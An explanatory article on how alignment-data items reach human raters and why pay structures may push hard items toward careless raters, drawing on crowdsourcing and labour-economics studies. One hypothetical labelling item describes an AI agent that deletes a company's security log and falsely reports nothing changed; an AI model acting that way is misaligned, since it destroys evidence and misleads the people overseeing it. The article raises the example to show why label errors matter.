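# Who labels the hardest alignment data: how raters and items are matched, and what the matching does to label quality

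## How does a particular item reach a particular rater?

AI chat models first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing, which leaves them fluent but not especially helpful, honest or safe. Developers then train them further on human judgements about how they should behave. These judgements, along with corrections and example answers that people write, make up alignment data. Raters (also called annotators, labellers or crowdworkers) are the people paid to supply it. An item is one thing to label, such as a prompt with two candidate answers. A task is a unit of work offered to raters, and may contain one item or several hundred.

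A large project has far more items than any one person can label, so each rater sees only a small share. Which items a rater sees may depend on the rater's own choice, a piece of software, an entrance test or a manager. Raters differ in skill and care, and some items are much easier to get wrong than others. If the careful raters mostly label the easy items, the labels on the hard ones will be worse than the project's average accuracy suggests.

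### What raters produce

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six families of AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found much the same process in all of them. Raters write example answers for a model to imitate and compare model-generated answers. Some developers also collect safety ratings, in which raters mark whether a single answer contains problems such as harmful advice or violent content. Some ask raters to write test prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming.

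Labeling relies heavily on comparisons because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the label still records which is less wrong.

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second AI model whose only output is a score. In an example from Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones, the other waves a hand at "basically just physics", and the rater picks the explanation. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the chosen answer scores higher. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, turns two scores *a* and *b* into a probability:

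P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises that chance to 88%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picks the answer with the two-point lead, the penalty is about 0.13. If the rater clicks the other answer by mistake, the penalty is about 2.13, and the correction to the scores is about seven times as strong. A wrong label therefore shifts the scores most when the reward model was confidently right. The formula doesn't include the rater's identity, so a tired guess counts as much as a specialist's verdict. Once the reward model is ready, developers train the chat model to produce answers that score well.

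Alignment data provide some direct evidence that the choice of raters can change the majority label. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict on those prompts depended on which raters the researchers counted, though the change does not show which verdict was right.

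Models now generate most of the data, according to Chalkidis. Developers still buy comparisons from people, and Lambert writes that the other main focus of human data today is new prompts, or challenging tasks at the frontier of what models can do. Those frontier tasks are probably harder than most of what raters used to see.

### Who makes the match

On an open marketplace, raters choose their own tasks. On the best-known one, Amazon Mechanical Turk, Amazon listed tasks with their pay and time limit, and raters could preview a task before accepting it. According to Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers*, any active rater could take any task unless the client added requirements. Amazon's *How It Works* advised clients to make tasks easy to complete, since raters tend to gravitate to interesting, straightforward work. Although this advice comes from a sales page rather than a measurement, it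 suggests that Amazon expected raters to take longer to pick up dull or difficult tasks.

Amazon Mechanical Turk closed on September 30, 2026. In The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, the rater and organiser Krista Pawloski describes years of decline in which many raters left for competing platforms. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people to train models. Mechanical Turk still matters as evidence because researchers tested so many of their methods on it.

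Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, describe the market as first come, first served for tasks, but note that platforms typically assign the items within a task at random or in rotation. A rater could therefore choose "judge chatbot answers" over "transcribe receipts", but could not pick out the easy chatbot answers without some way to return the others. Many systems provide one. In *Working on Tasks*, WorkFusion tells raters to return a task that is too complex, because a client may reject a wrong answer, which lowers the rater's approval rate.

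In a queue, software gives the rater the next item. Whoever configured the project chose the order, and may never have thought of it as a choice about raters. By default, RedBrick AI, a labelling platform, gives the oldest item to the first rater who asks. If a client uploads a batch with the hard items at the front, they go to whoever logs in first that morning, so the matching isn't random. HumanSignal's *How to Configure Task Assignment Settings for Optimal Workflow* lists other orders, including "uncertainty sampling", which generally means putting the items a model is least sure about first. Raters who log in early would then get the hardest items.

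A skip button gives raters some choice over which items they label. Under the basic rule in Label Studio's *Skipping tasks*, a skipped item moves from one rater's queue to another's, and if everybody skips it, it stays unlabelled. HumanSignal, which sells the enterprise version of the same software, lets the manager return a skipped item to the same rater, pass it to others, or hold it until someone reassigns it. If the item is passed on, the rater who eventually agrees to label it may not be able to label it well.

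In a tiered system, the client or platform sets a test or requires a credential, and only raters who qualify can take the work. The tests often use gold items, whose correct label is already known. Which raters qualify depends on the test. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on how often they agreed with its own researchers. Anthropic's early project, by Chalkidis's account, favoured its most prolific raters and did not filter on label quality. These two criteria probably selected different people. A tier only narrows the pool of raters, who then choose their own tasks or receive them from a queue.

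In a managed team, a supervisor assigns the work and raters see only their own assignments. This arrangement probably matters most for current alignment data, since Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the datasets behind the most popular language models. Vendors schedule raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead and give priority to customers with big budgets or influential brands. So part of the matching happens between companies, before any supervisor has looked at an item, and a small developer with hard mathematics items may get whichever raters are left. A typical contract runs for about six weeks. The first weeks go to calibration, and clients expect to throw away more of the early batches, so the same item could go to a less practised rater in week one than in week five. Lambert writes as a practitioner and gives no counts, but the account is directly about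 alignment data.

Projects can combine these arrangements, for instance by requiring raters to pass a test, then giving them items from a queue and letting them skip some. Researchers have also designed many algorithms for routing, in which a system decides which rater, group or model receives an item, but Hettiachchi and colleagues saw little commercial use of them as of 2021.

### Difficulty, unpleasantness and safety importance

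People who worry about "hard" alignment items often have three different properties in mind.

Difficulty is how likely a typical rater is to label the item wrongly. For example, an item might contain two proofs of a theorem about prime numbers, one of which divides on its ninth line by something that might be zero. Most raters will miss the mistake. The content won't upset anyone, and a wrong label makes the model only very slightly worse at number theory.

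Unpleasantness is how upsetting an item is for the rater to read. Suppose an adult user has asked for a gruesome 300-word horror story, and the rater has to say which of two versions kept to that length. One is 900 words long, so anyone can answer correctly, and a mistake would matter little, but the rater still has to read both stories.

Safety importance is how much damage a wrong label could do. For example, a user asks an AI agent to tidy up a company's server. In one answer the agent asks before deleting the security log, and in the other it deletes the log and reports that nothing has changed. The item is dull and easy to label, but a reward model that learned the wrong preference from it would train an agent to destroy evidence and lie about it.

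An item's difficulty makes errors more likely, its importance makes them more harmful, and its unpleasantness changes who is willing to label it. Raters who choose items by pay and effort will notice that an item is slow or disgusting, but they have no particular reason to notice that it is important unless the client tells them or pays more for it. Evidence that raters avoid gore is therefore weak evidence that they avoid difficult items, and almost no evidence about whether they avoid important ones.

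The overlap between the properties also seems to be shifting. Early safety ratings dealt largely with sexual, violent or hateful text, which is unpleasant and often easy to recognise. Chalkidis finds that developers have since widened the scope of harmlessness to include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. An answer about laboratory technique may be bland to read but hard to judge without training in the field.

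Calling an item difficult assumes that it has a correct label, and some alignment items may not have one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often give responses without holding any opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. Where a developer has a written policy, the correct label is the one the policy implies. The InstructGPT researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, which makes the correct label the one they would have given. Where there is neither a policy nor a fact to check, it may not mean much to say that the weaker rater got it wrong.

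### Sorting, with random assignment as the baseline

Random assignment is the natural baseline for comparison, though not necessarily a good design. The propensity is the probability that a given rater labels a given item. Under random assignment, propensities do not depend on the item's characteristics, so hard and easy items get the same mix of raters, apart from chance.

A selection effect is any pattern in the labels that arises because the raters who labelled an item were not drawn at random from the pool. It need not involve skill. For example, if only people untroubled by violence agree to rate violent text, the ratings may be lenient even though those raters are as careful as anyone. Sorting is a narrower kind of selection effect that does involve skill. In positive sorting, better raters get the harder items, and in negative sorting, weaker raters get them.

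Suppose half the raters in a large pool are careful and half are careless. Software offers each item to a rater at random, and if that rater skips it, the item goes to someone else. Nobody skips easy items, so careless raters supply 50% of those labels. On hard items, careful raters notice the difficulty and skip 60% of the time, while careless raters skip 10%. Careless raters then supply 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, of the labels on hard items. This is negative sorting, though nobody intended it. Careless raters might instead skip hard items more often than careful raters do, because they are in a hurry and hard items take longer. If the two skip rates are swapped, the careless share falls to 31%, which is positive sorting with the same software. The direction of sorting therefore depends on how raters of different quality behave in a system as well as on the system's design.

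### What researchers disclose about their raters

It would be easier to find out how items reach raters if people who publish labelled data recorded who labelled which item. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked what authors in natural language processing, the field that studies language software, report about labelling. They used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labelling jobs from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

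Authors reported how they recruited raters for 90.4% of the jobs and reported expertise for 86.5%. But the expertise figure includes jobs classed during extraction as needing no special knowledge, which make up about 40% of the total by the study's counts, so authors reported an actual level of expertise for fewer than half. They mentioned training for only 18.7% of jobs and language proficiency for 24.0%, and they released usable guidelines for 34.1%.

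Recruitment has shifted away from open crowds. Crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% of jobs in 2018–2021 to 25.0% in 2022–2025, while named groups such as students, experts and hired assistants rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. Findings from open crowds may therefore apply less well to recent data.

These percentages are uncertain. The AI model matched the human-checked answer on recruitment only 59% of the time, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that searching for papers that advertise their human labelling probably makes reporting look better than it is. More important for matching, none of the 26 categories in their scheme covers how items reached raters or which rater labelled which item. The closest is the number of items per rater, which authors reported for under a quarter of jobs.

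All of that concerns academic papers, most of which are not about alignment. AI developers disclose less. Chalkidis, whose audit ran to August 2025, found that the early GPT, Claude and Llama projects were well documented but that documentation then declined steeply. For the most recent models, he found almost nothing on who the raters were or how the developers chose them.

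## Why might competition leave hard items to weaker raters?

The case for negative sorting, in which hard items go to weaker raters, rests mostly on economic reasoning because AI developers disclose so little about how items reach raters. On marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk, clients pay a piece rate, a fixed sum per completed task regardless of how long it takes. Hard items take longer and are more likely to be rejected, so they pay less per hour. Skilled raters usually have better uses for their time, so they should be the first to refuse hard items.

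### The arithmetic of a hard item

Under a piece rate, a rater earns:

hourly earnings = pay per item × chance of acceptance × 60 / minutes per item

Suppose every item pays $0.50 and the client accepts everything. A skilled rater needs 1 minute for an easy item and 4 minutes for a hard one, and so earns $30 an hour on easy items and $7.50 on hard ones. This rater has other work available and won't label for less than $12 an hour, which economists call the rater's reservation wage. A careless rater needs 2 minutes for an easy item and 3 for a hard one, earns $15 and $10 an hour, and has a reservation wage of $5.

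Both raters prefer the easy items, but those run out. Once only hard items remain, the skilled rater leaves for other work, and the careless rater stays and labels them, though nobody planned this.

The careless rater is slower on easy items but faster on hard ones because they skip the checking that hard items need. With the pair of proofs in which one divides by something that might be zero, the skilled rater checks every line, while the careless rater skims the openings and picks the proof that looks more professional. The argument depends on this difference. A rater who lacked skill but made an honest attempt might need 10 minutes, which comes to $3 an hour, and would refuse the item too. So the prediction applies mainly to people who skip the hard part of the work, and much less to people who are merely less able.

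The obvious remedy is to pay more for hard items. The table shows hourly earnings on hard items at several prices, with the price of easy items held at $0.50.

| Pay per hard item | Skilled rater | Careless rater |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $7.50 | $10 |
| $0.80 | $12 | $16 |
| $1.00 | $15 | $20 |
| $2.00 | $30 | $40 |

If the client doubles the pay for hard items to $1, the skilled rater accepts them, but the careless rater gains more from the rise and may take them first. The careless rater now earns more on hard items ($20) than on easy ones ($15) and so has a reason to seek them out, while the skilled rater still earns the most on easy items ($30). With these numbers, hard items are the careless rater's first choice and the skilled rater's second at any price between $0.75 and $2.

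Rejection further discourages raters with a reputation to protect. Suppose the client rejects a fifth of the hard items from both raters. At $1 an item, the skilled rater's earnings fall to $12 an hour, which is just enough for them to accept the work. But clients can exclude raters with a poor record, so a rejection also reduces future work. If that loss is worth $0.50 per rejection, the skilled rater makes only $0.70 per hard item on average, or $10.50 an hour, and refuses again. A careless rater whose record already rules out the best tasks loses less from each rejection.

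Clients on Mechanical Turk mostly set prices by rules of thumb, and inaccurately, according to *Increased efficiency through pricing in online labor markets*, though they could in principle price each item by its difficulty. One reason clients and workers don't negotiate, according to *The Economics of Crowdsourcing*, is that each piece of work is so small that writing a custom contract would cost far more than the work itself. Clients also often can't tell which items are hard until someone competent has worked through them.

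### Do better raters hold out for more?

The argument depends on reservation wages differing between raters and on the better raters having the higher ones. Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, studied the first of these conditions. They varied what raters on Mechanical Turk could earn, fitted a model to the responses, and estimated a median reservation wage of $1.38 an hour. The estimates roughly followed a log-normal distribution, with most raters near the low end and a minority requiring much more. Some raters would therefore accept a poorly paid item while others would turn it down.

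The median deserves little weight. Horton wrote in *Performative economics, or how my paper is used in wage negotiations* (2017) that it rested on strong assumptions and a very unusual task, and called it "a silly number that shouldn't anchor wages". The experiments also revealed some target earners, who seemed to aim for totals divisible by five. A rater just short of a target might accept a badly paid item that the earnings formula predicts they would refuse.

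Hassairi (2017), in *Essays on Labor Supply*, offers some evidence that raters who hold out for higher pay are also better raters. In a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, researchers recruited about 1,800 raters over six days to mark images as suitable or unsuitable for sensitive audiences. They varied the pay offered at random, which gave an indication of each rater's reservation wage, the lowest amount the rater would accept. They then compared the raters' answers with their own. Raters with higher reservation wages did better work, and quality was about twice as strongly linked to reservation wages as to the pay offered. Hassairi concluded that higher pay improved the work more by changing who accepted the task than by making people try harder.

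In an earlier field experiment in Malawi, however, people with higher reservation wages were less productive. Hassairi attributes this to a labour market where people could not choose work that suited their skills. That may be right, but the explanation was offered after the results were known.

Hassairi also tested whether raters avoid unattractive work when the pay stays the same. In one experiment, raters supplied five keywords for each of five images. The researchers randomly varied the share of gruesome images, whether raters had to pass a 15-question test first, and whether the posted approval rate was around 93% or 56%. Gruesome images, the test and the low approval rate all made raters less likely to take the job. Across this experiment and a similar one on letter-writing, offsetting such a drawback would have taken a raise of 60% to 335% of the average pay offered.

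These large effects support the claim that the risk of rejection drives raters away. But none of the changes made an item harder to label correctly, and tagging photographs is very different from judging an AI model's answers. The effects also mostly disappeared when Hassairi looked only at raters who had accepted the job. A developer who studied only its active raters could wrongly conclude that raters don't mind the conditions, because those who did mind never took the job.

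### Skill goes where it pays

Labour economists' general account of this kind of self-selection is the Roy model, which A. D. Roy published in 1951. Roy imagined people choosing between hunting rabbits and fishing, where fishing takes more skill, and asked whether the best hunters would hunt and the best fishermen fish. The answer depends on how widely each skill varies, whether the same people tend to be good at both, and what tools are available.

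Suppose that people who are good at fishing are usually good at catching rabbits too, that almost anyone can catch rabbits, and that an expert catches ten times as many fish as a beginner. The most able people will then fish, because skill earns them more there. This positive sorting happens without anyone organising it.

Paying a flat rate per label reverses this. An expert fisherman keeps the extra fish, but a rater who spots the error on the ninth line of a proof gets the same fifty cents as one who misses it. In the worked example, skill doubles a rater's earnings on easy items and cuts them by a quarter on hard ones, so the skilled rater does the easy items. Raising the flat rate can't fix this, because the skilled rater would still earn only three-quarters of what the careless one does on hard items.

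### Hidden skill and hidden effort

Wang and Ipeirotis (2013), in *A Framework for Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing*, name two problems that arise when a company gives small tasks to strangers who come and go. The first is adverse selection. The company can't tell good raters from bad ones in advance, so its offer may mostly attract people it would rather not have. The second is moral hazard, which means that people may work less carefully once they have accepted a task because the company can't observe their effort.

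In the worked example, the skilled rater's departure is adverse selection. Even if the skilled rater stayed, moral hazard could spoil the same label, because guessing after one minute earns $30 an hour and checking the hard item properly earns only $7.50. The sorting argument assumes that conscientious people would rather leave than guess. If some of them stay and guess, the label will still be bad, even though a highly rated person is on record as having done the hard item.

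Both problems get worse as items get harder, because checking the label gets more expensive. Wang and Ipeirotis raise the case where verifying an answer costs about as much as producing it. A client can see at a glance whether a photograph contains a dog, but checking a verdict on two proofs requires someone able to find the error, and that is probably the kind of person who turned the item down.

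### How low pay can feed on itself

Economists call a market where buyers can't judge quality a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car. Buyers offer a price based on the average car, so owners of good cars don't sell, and the average gets worse. In *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* (2011), Ipeirotis applied the idea to Mechanical Turk, where buyers couldn't pick out the good raters in an anonymous crowd and effective wages of $1 an hour were not uncommon.

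The same thing could happen to the hard items in the example. Suppose a label from a skilled rater is worth $1.20 to the client and one from a careless rater is worth $0.40. If each kind of rater supplies half the labels, the average label is worth $0.80, and paying that much is just enough to keep the skilled raters, who earn $12 an hour at that price. Now suppose the careless raters claim items faster and supply two-thirds of the labels. The average value falls to about $0.67. If the client cuts the price to match, the skilled raters make only $10 an hour and leave. The remaining labels are worth $0.40 each, and the careless raters still earn $8 an hour at that price, so they are willing to stay. The client would gladly have paid $0.80 for a careful label, and the skilled raters would have accepted that, but the client couldn't tell the two kinds of rater apart.

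A good reputation system would solve this, but Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2016) report in *Boomerang* that raters' acceptance rates on Mechanical Turk were often above 97% regardless of the quality of their work. Many clients never rejected even terrible work because they didn't want to deal with the complaints. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a downward spiral in which clients cut pay to cover the risk of bad work, and raters respond with worse work.

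Evidence for the separate steps is mixed. In a field experiment, Chen and Horton's *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?* found that people quit in response to proposed pay cuts, though a reasonable justification could placate them. This supports the claim that pay cuts drive people out, but the spiral also depends on the better raters leaving first.

It is also unclear whether higher pay can reverse the damage. Kingsley, Gray and Suri note in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* that the crowdsourcing literature finds no improvement in quality when clients pay more, but Hassairi found that higher pay did improve the work. The results may differ because Hassairi's experiment gave each arriving rater a randomly chosen price, so good raters rarely had to beat others to well-paid work. On an open market, a higher price attracts everybody,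 including people who are quick because they are careless. If this explains the difference, a pay cut could drive good raters away, and a later raise might not restore quality.

### When the argument reverses

If a project pays $15 an hour, the skilled rater earns as much per hour on hard items as on easy ones and no longer loses money by reading to the ninth line. But a rater who can make $30 an hour on easy piece-rate items elsewhere won't sign up for $15, while the careless rater, who never made more than $15 an hour at $0.50 an item, probably will. Hourly pay can therefore fix how items are matched to raters within a project and still attract a weaker pool of raters.

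Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, measured how hourly pay affects both who accepts the work and how much they produce. Data-entry workers chose between a standard piece rate and a randomly set hourly wage. Before they started, Herbst raised some of the accepted hourly wages to the top rate. He could then compare people who had accepted different offers but received the same pay, so any difference in their output reflected who they were and not what they earned. Hourly pay reduced the value of output by 6.4% of the average. Raising the hourly offer by 10% attracted an extra worker whose productivity was higher by 1.6% of the average, so low hourly offers attracted weaker workers. This pattern remained after adjusting for demographics and work experience, which suggests that screening on such characteristics would only partly help.

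A client worried about hard items may accept a 6% loss of output. But data entry is easier to measure than judgement, and on alignment data the lost effort might lead to wrong labels instead of slower work.

**Clients can pay only for correct labels.** Suppose the client pays $1 for a hard item only when the label is correct, and the skilled rater is right 90% of the time and the careless one 50%. They now earn $13.50 and $10 an hour, so the skilled rater earns more on hard items. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that bonuses for high-quality work improved quality on some Mechanical Turk tasks. But a coin flip is right half the time when an item asks which of two answers is better, and $10 is still twice the careless rater's reservation wage, so paying only for correct labels won't get rid of guessers at that price. A test or credential can keep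 them out altogether if it measures the right skill.

**Interest in the problem.** A rater's reservation wage can vary from item to item. A mathematician who is bored of rating chatbot small talk might happily examine a flawed proof for $7.50 an hour, while a careless rater would not enjoy it. If enough skilled raters feel as the mathematician does, they will seek out hard items without extra pay. This helps only when the difficulty is interesting, not when an item is hard because its instructions are confusing, or when it is important but dull.

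A client can drive away weak raters by rejecting their labels. At $0.50 per hard item, the careless rater gives up once the client accepts fewer than half of their labels. At $1, they give up only when the client accepts fewer than a quarter, so the raise that attracts the skilled rater also makes the careless one harder to drive away.

Skilled raters may also avoid tasks where they expect arbitrary rejections. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, analysed 437 of raters' comments about Mechanical Turk's terms and identified rejection as a major risk for raters. Unfair rejections could come from unclear instructions, badly designed tasks, technical errors or malicious clients.

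Gaikwad and colleagues tried to make the threat more selective by showing raters how often a client rejected people with ratings similar to their own. Strong raters then needn't worry about clients who reject only weak work. In their field experiments, raters responded to this information, and clients who knew that raters could see it accepted and rejected work more accurately. But clients can only be accurate about labels they can judge. If they check hard items by majority vote, and most raters miss the error in the proof, they will reject the one rater who found it.

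## Do experienced raters leave unattractive tasks to newcomers?

If raters with better options turn down work that pays badly for the effort, experienced raters should be the first to refuse it. Research on Mechanical Turk partly supports this. Experienced raters judged poor tasks much more harshly than newcomers did, and they probably reached the good ones sooner. But the poor tasks in this research were mostly ones that paid badly or risked rejection, which aren't necessarily hard to label. All of these studies predate Mechanical Turk's closure, and none used alignment data.

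### How the two groups judge a task

In *The Expertise Involved in Deciding which HITs are Worth Doing on Amazon*, Hanrahan, Chen and colleagues (2021) first coded 898 comments about 119 clients from Turkopticon, a browser add-on that raters use to review clients. (HITs are tasks on Mechanical Turk.) Complaints about poor tasks were most often about rejection, followed by low pay, bad communication and difficulty. So difficulty puts raters off, but less than the other three problems do.

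The researchers then showed raters screenshots of 50 real tasks. Three experts and three newcomers judged each task, giving 150 judgements per group. The experts held Masters status, which Amazon gave to raters it considered elite, and the newcomers had completed fewer than 500 tasks. Everyone rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the task was fair and that they would accept it.

On average the newcomers gave 3.37 for fairness and the experts 2.47. To show how large such a gap is, Hanrahan and colleagues used Hedges' g, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of ratings inside the groups:

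g = (newcomers' average − experts' average) / pooled standard deviation

The full formula also corrects for sample size, but the correction has little effect here. Across all 50 tasks, g was 0.67, so the gap of 0.9 points was about two-thirds of the typical spread.

The gap came almost entirely from the poor tasks. The researchers used reviews on Turkopticon and a similar site, TurkerView, to class 21 tasks as good and 29 as poor. For the good tasks g was 0.159 (95% interval −0.19 to 0.52), and for the poor ones it was 1.17 (0.83 to 1.52). If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen newcomer's rating would be higher than a randomly chosen expert's about 54% of the time on good tasks and 80% of the time on poor ones. The interval for good tasks is wide enough that the groups may have disagreed moderately there too.

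The raters' explanations suggest why they disagreed. The table counts how many of each group's 150 judgements mentioned each consideration.

| Consideration | Experts | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of any kind | 115 | 60 |
| Pay per hour | 55 | 7 |
| The separate steps the task would take | 71 | 1 |
| Whether they could complete the task | 1 | 46 |

One task paid $0.08 for a survey of 55 questions. A newcomer gave it the top score for fairness because it was easy to understand. An expert gave it the bottom score, estimating that it could take half an hour, which comes to $0.16 an hour. Another task paid $0.05 for copying the source code of a web page. A newcomer called it very unfair, assuming it would take a minute, which comes to $3 an hour. The experts thought it could be fair if the page loaded quickly, and one of the researchers finished it in about 15 seconds, a rate of $12 an hour.

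The experts liked simple work when it was quick, but they tended to judge tasks more harshly than the online reviews did when the tasks took a long time or needed close attention to detail. Many hard items require both time and close attention, so this is the study's most direct support for negative sorting. One expert also objected to clients who reject any answer that differs from the majority's.

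These are still opinions about screenshots of tasks that nobody had to do. Half of the tasks required Masters status, so newcomers couldn't have accepted them. The effect sizes are also for ratings of fairness rather than willingness to accept a task. Average ratings for "fair" and "I would accept this" were nearly identical across the whole sample, which suggests that the two go together, but raters short of work may accept tasks they consider unfair.

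### When newcomers copy the high earners

Savage, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Becoming the Super Turker*, recorded what raters did as well as what they said. They first surveyed raters who had completed more than 10,000 tasks and earned more than the US minimum wage, then looked for a short sequence of checks that many of them shared. It came out as a three-step rule:

1. If TurkerView has an hourly pay figure for the client, work for them only if it is above $8.29.
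2. If it doesn't, but Turkopticon has a fairness score, work for them only if it is above 3.69 out of 5.
3. If neither site has the information, take only tasks that pay more than $0.23.

In October 2018, the researchers recruited 100 newcomers, each with fewer than 500 completed tasks, and randomly split them into two groups of 50. A browser add-on recorded which tasks they took and how long they spent. Everyone worked as usual for six days. For the next six, one group was told to follow the rule and earned a $0.10 bonus for each completed task that met it. The earnings figures exclude these bonuses.

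Over the whole experiment, tasks that met the rule paid newcomers a median of $7.04 an hour, against $3.27 for the rest. This comparison is partly circular, since the first step picks clients with a record of good hourly pay. The third step is a better test because it uses only the posted price. On the 979 tasks from clients with no reviews on either site, the median was $3.97 an hour for tasks that met the rule and $2.76 for the others. Newcomers also took longer to find tasks that met the rule, typically 61 seconds against 9 seconds for tasks that didn't. Counting search time, the overall medians fall to $4.12 and $2.13 an hour.

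The randomised part of the experiment is much weaker evidence. Before the second stage, 51 of the 100 newcomers uninstalled the add-on. Savage and colleagues then excluded members of the control group who already followed the rule and members of the treated group who never did, leaving 21 treated raters and 11 controls. These exclusions alone could make the rule look better. The controls' median pay fell from $1.55 to $1.19 an hour, while the treated raters' held roughly steady, going from $2.16 to $1.93. Tasks were harder to find in the second week, so the rule may have protected newcomers from a drop in pay, but it's hard to be confident with so few raters left.

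The rule may be more informative about sorting than the pay figures. It doesn't include difficulty, so workers who follow it would accept a hard task from a client with a good record and reject an easy one from a client who underpays. The first two checks also depend on the client's record, so all of a client's items get the same score, whether easy or hard. High earners who follow such a rule would avoid hard items only where the client rejects too much of the work or doesn't pay for the extra time.

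Savage and colleagues suggest that some newcomers ignored the rule because they lacked the qualifications for the tasks it selected.

### Getting to the good tasks first

Raters choose among the tasks they can find. For *Task Search in a Human Computation Market*, Chilton, Horton and colleagues (2010) copied Mechanical Turk's search results about every 30 seconds and analysed 32 hours of this data to see which listings' available items fell fastest. Raters mostly sorted by the newest tasks or by the number of items available, and looked mainly at the first page or two of results. Some clients kept reposting their tasks to stay at the top.

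The researchers also posted the same short survey under different settings. One version paid $0.01 and appeared near the top of several sort orders. It recruited raters about 30 times as fast as a version that paid $0.05 but appeared in the middle of every order. The faster version also carried the keyword "survey", which raters often searched for, so position may not explain the whole difference. Across all the versions, about half of the respondents found the survey on the first two pages of results, but a quarter found it beyond page 10. Still, a task that nobody takes may just be hard to find. Chilton and colleagues didn't compare experienced raters with newcomers, but raters who know where good tasks appear and check often presumably see them sooner.

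Task-catching scripts made checking for tasks faster. A rater enters the clients or kinds of task they want, and the script repeatedly checks the marketplace, accepts matching tasks as soon as they appear and holds them in a queue. *Investigating the Amazon Mechanical Turk Market Through Tool Design* (Hanrahan, Martin and colleagues, 2019) reported that raters grabbed good tasks "within seconds". *The Perpetual Work Life of Crowdworkers* (Williams, Mark and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 360 raters in which high earners used more tools than others.

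By 2024, specialists were no longer the only raters with tools for finding tasks. In a survey of Mechanical Turk raters reported in *Exploring Crowdworkers' Perceptions, Current Practices, and Desired Practices Regarding Using Non-Workstation Devices* (2024), 86% used at least one tool to find or accept tasks, and 46% used two or more. Raters still complained that tasks disappeared instantly. Some also lost good tasks that their scripts had accepted, because the time limit ran out while they were away from their desks.

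*The unintended consequences of automated scripts in crowdwork platforms*, by Xie, Zamani and Checco, simulates how scripts that claim items automatically affect the raters who don't use them. The model had 50 raters and 500 items, each of which took about half a minute. When a fifth of the raters used scripts, those raters completed about 30 items each and the others about 5. The script users also claimed more items than they could finish, so items expired in their queues while other raters had nothing to do. When 90% of raters used scripts, the work was spread almost as evenly as when nobody did. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that script users claim everything they can, but they suggest that scripts create the largest gap when only a minority of raters uses them.

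Scripts are a poor way to avoid hard items, because they accept each item before the rater has read it. But a rater with a full queue could finish the quick items and let the slow ones expire, which would pass the hard items on to other people. The simulation can't test this, since all its items had the same expected length.

### What newcomers take, and why

Many of the better-paid tasks on Mechanical Turk were closed to newcomers, no matter how quickly they tried to claim them. Kummerfeld (2021) reports in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* that 19% of tasks required a minimum number of previously approved tasks. Those tasks paid a median of $4.14 an hour, while raters overall earned a median of $2.54. Clients commonly set the minimum at 5,000 or more. Kummerfeld estimated from a handful of Reddit discussions that reaching 5,000 took about 2.25 months,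 or nearly 200 hours at 20 hours a week, though raters in those discussions reported anything from a month to a year.

Workshop notes from the Community Data Science Collective describe newcomers as having only "the dregs" to choose from. The writer spent about eight minutes drawing boxes around palm fruits for $0.90, and the client rejected the work because it had taken more than five minutes. This is one person's experience, and not all of the best tasks were restricted. In the sample that Hanrahan and colleagues collected, reviewers rated as fair 10 of the 25 tasks that required Masters status and 14 of the 25 that anyone could take. Kummerfeld suggests that newcomers may also get the unpleasant tasks that experienced raters refuse, but did not measure this.

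Newcomers have good reason to accept low pay, because each approved task brings them closer to the thresholds. A guide on one raters' forum advised them to put approvals ahead of money for their first 1,000 tasks. A newcomer who takes a $0.02 task may therefore be working to qualify for better tasks, and may be just as careful as the expert who refuses it.

The same incentive should make newcomers wary of hard items. One rejection lowers a rater's approval rate by one percentage point if they have 100 tasks on record, but by only 0.02 points if they have 5,000. This fits the explanations that Hanrahan and colleagues collected, in which newcomers often asked whether they could complete a task and experts almost never did. Newcomers seem to tolerate low pay much better than the risk of failing. If so, easy and badly paid tasks will go to newcomers, but hard and badly paid tasks may put off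 both groups. Those tasks would be left to people who don't expect to be caught guessing, however experienced they are.

### Experience and accuracy

Even if experienced raters leave hard tasks to newcomers, the labels get worse only if the newcomers are less accurate. Kummerfeld tested this by dividing raters into 15 groups based on their number of approved tasks and the percentage of their work that clients had approved. About 15 raters from each group did each of two tasks. In the harder task, raters had to find every mention, direct or indirect, of two particular people or things in a 244-word document. In the easier one, they judged how positive or negative some phrases were.

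Approval rate mattered more consistently than experience. On the harder task, fewer than a quarter of raters scored well in any group with an approval rate below 99%, however many tasks they had done. Among raters at 99% or above, those with more experience did better. On the easier task, the moderately experienced raters in this high-approval group did worse than both the least and the most experienced. Kummerfeld concluded that clients could lower the experience threshold to 2,500 tasks without losing much quality. Each group had 15 people, so two or three unusual raters could change its result, and the finer patterns are uncertain.

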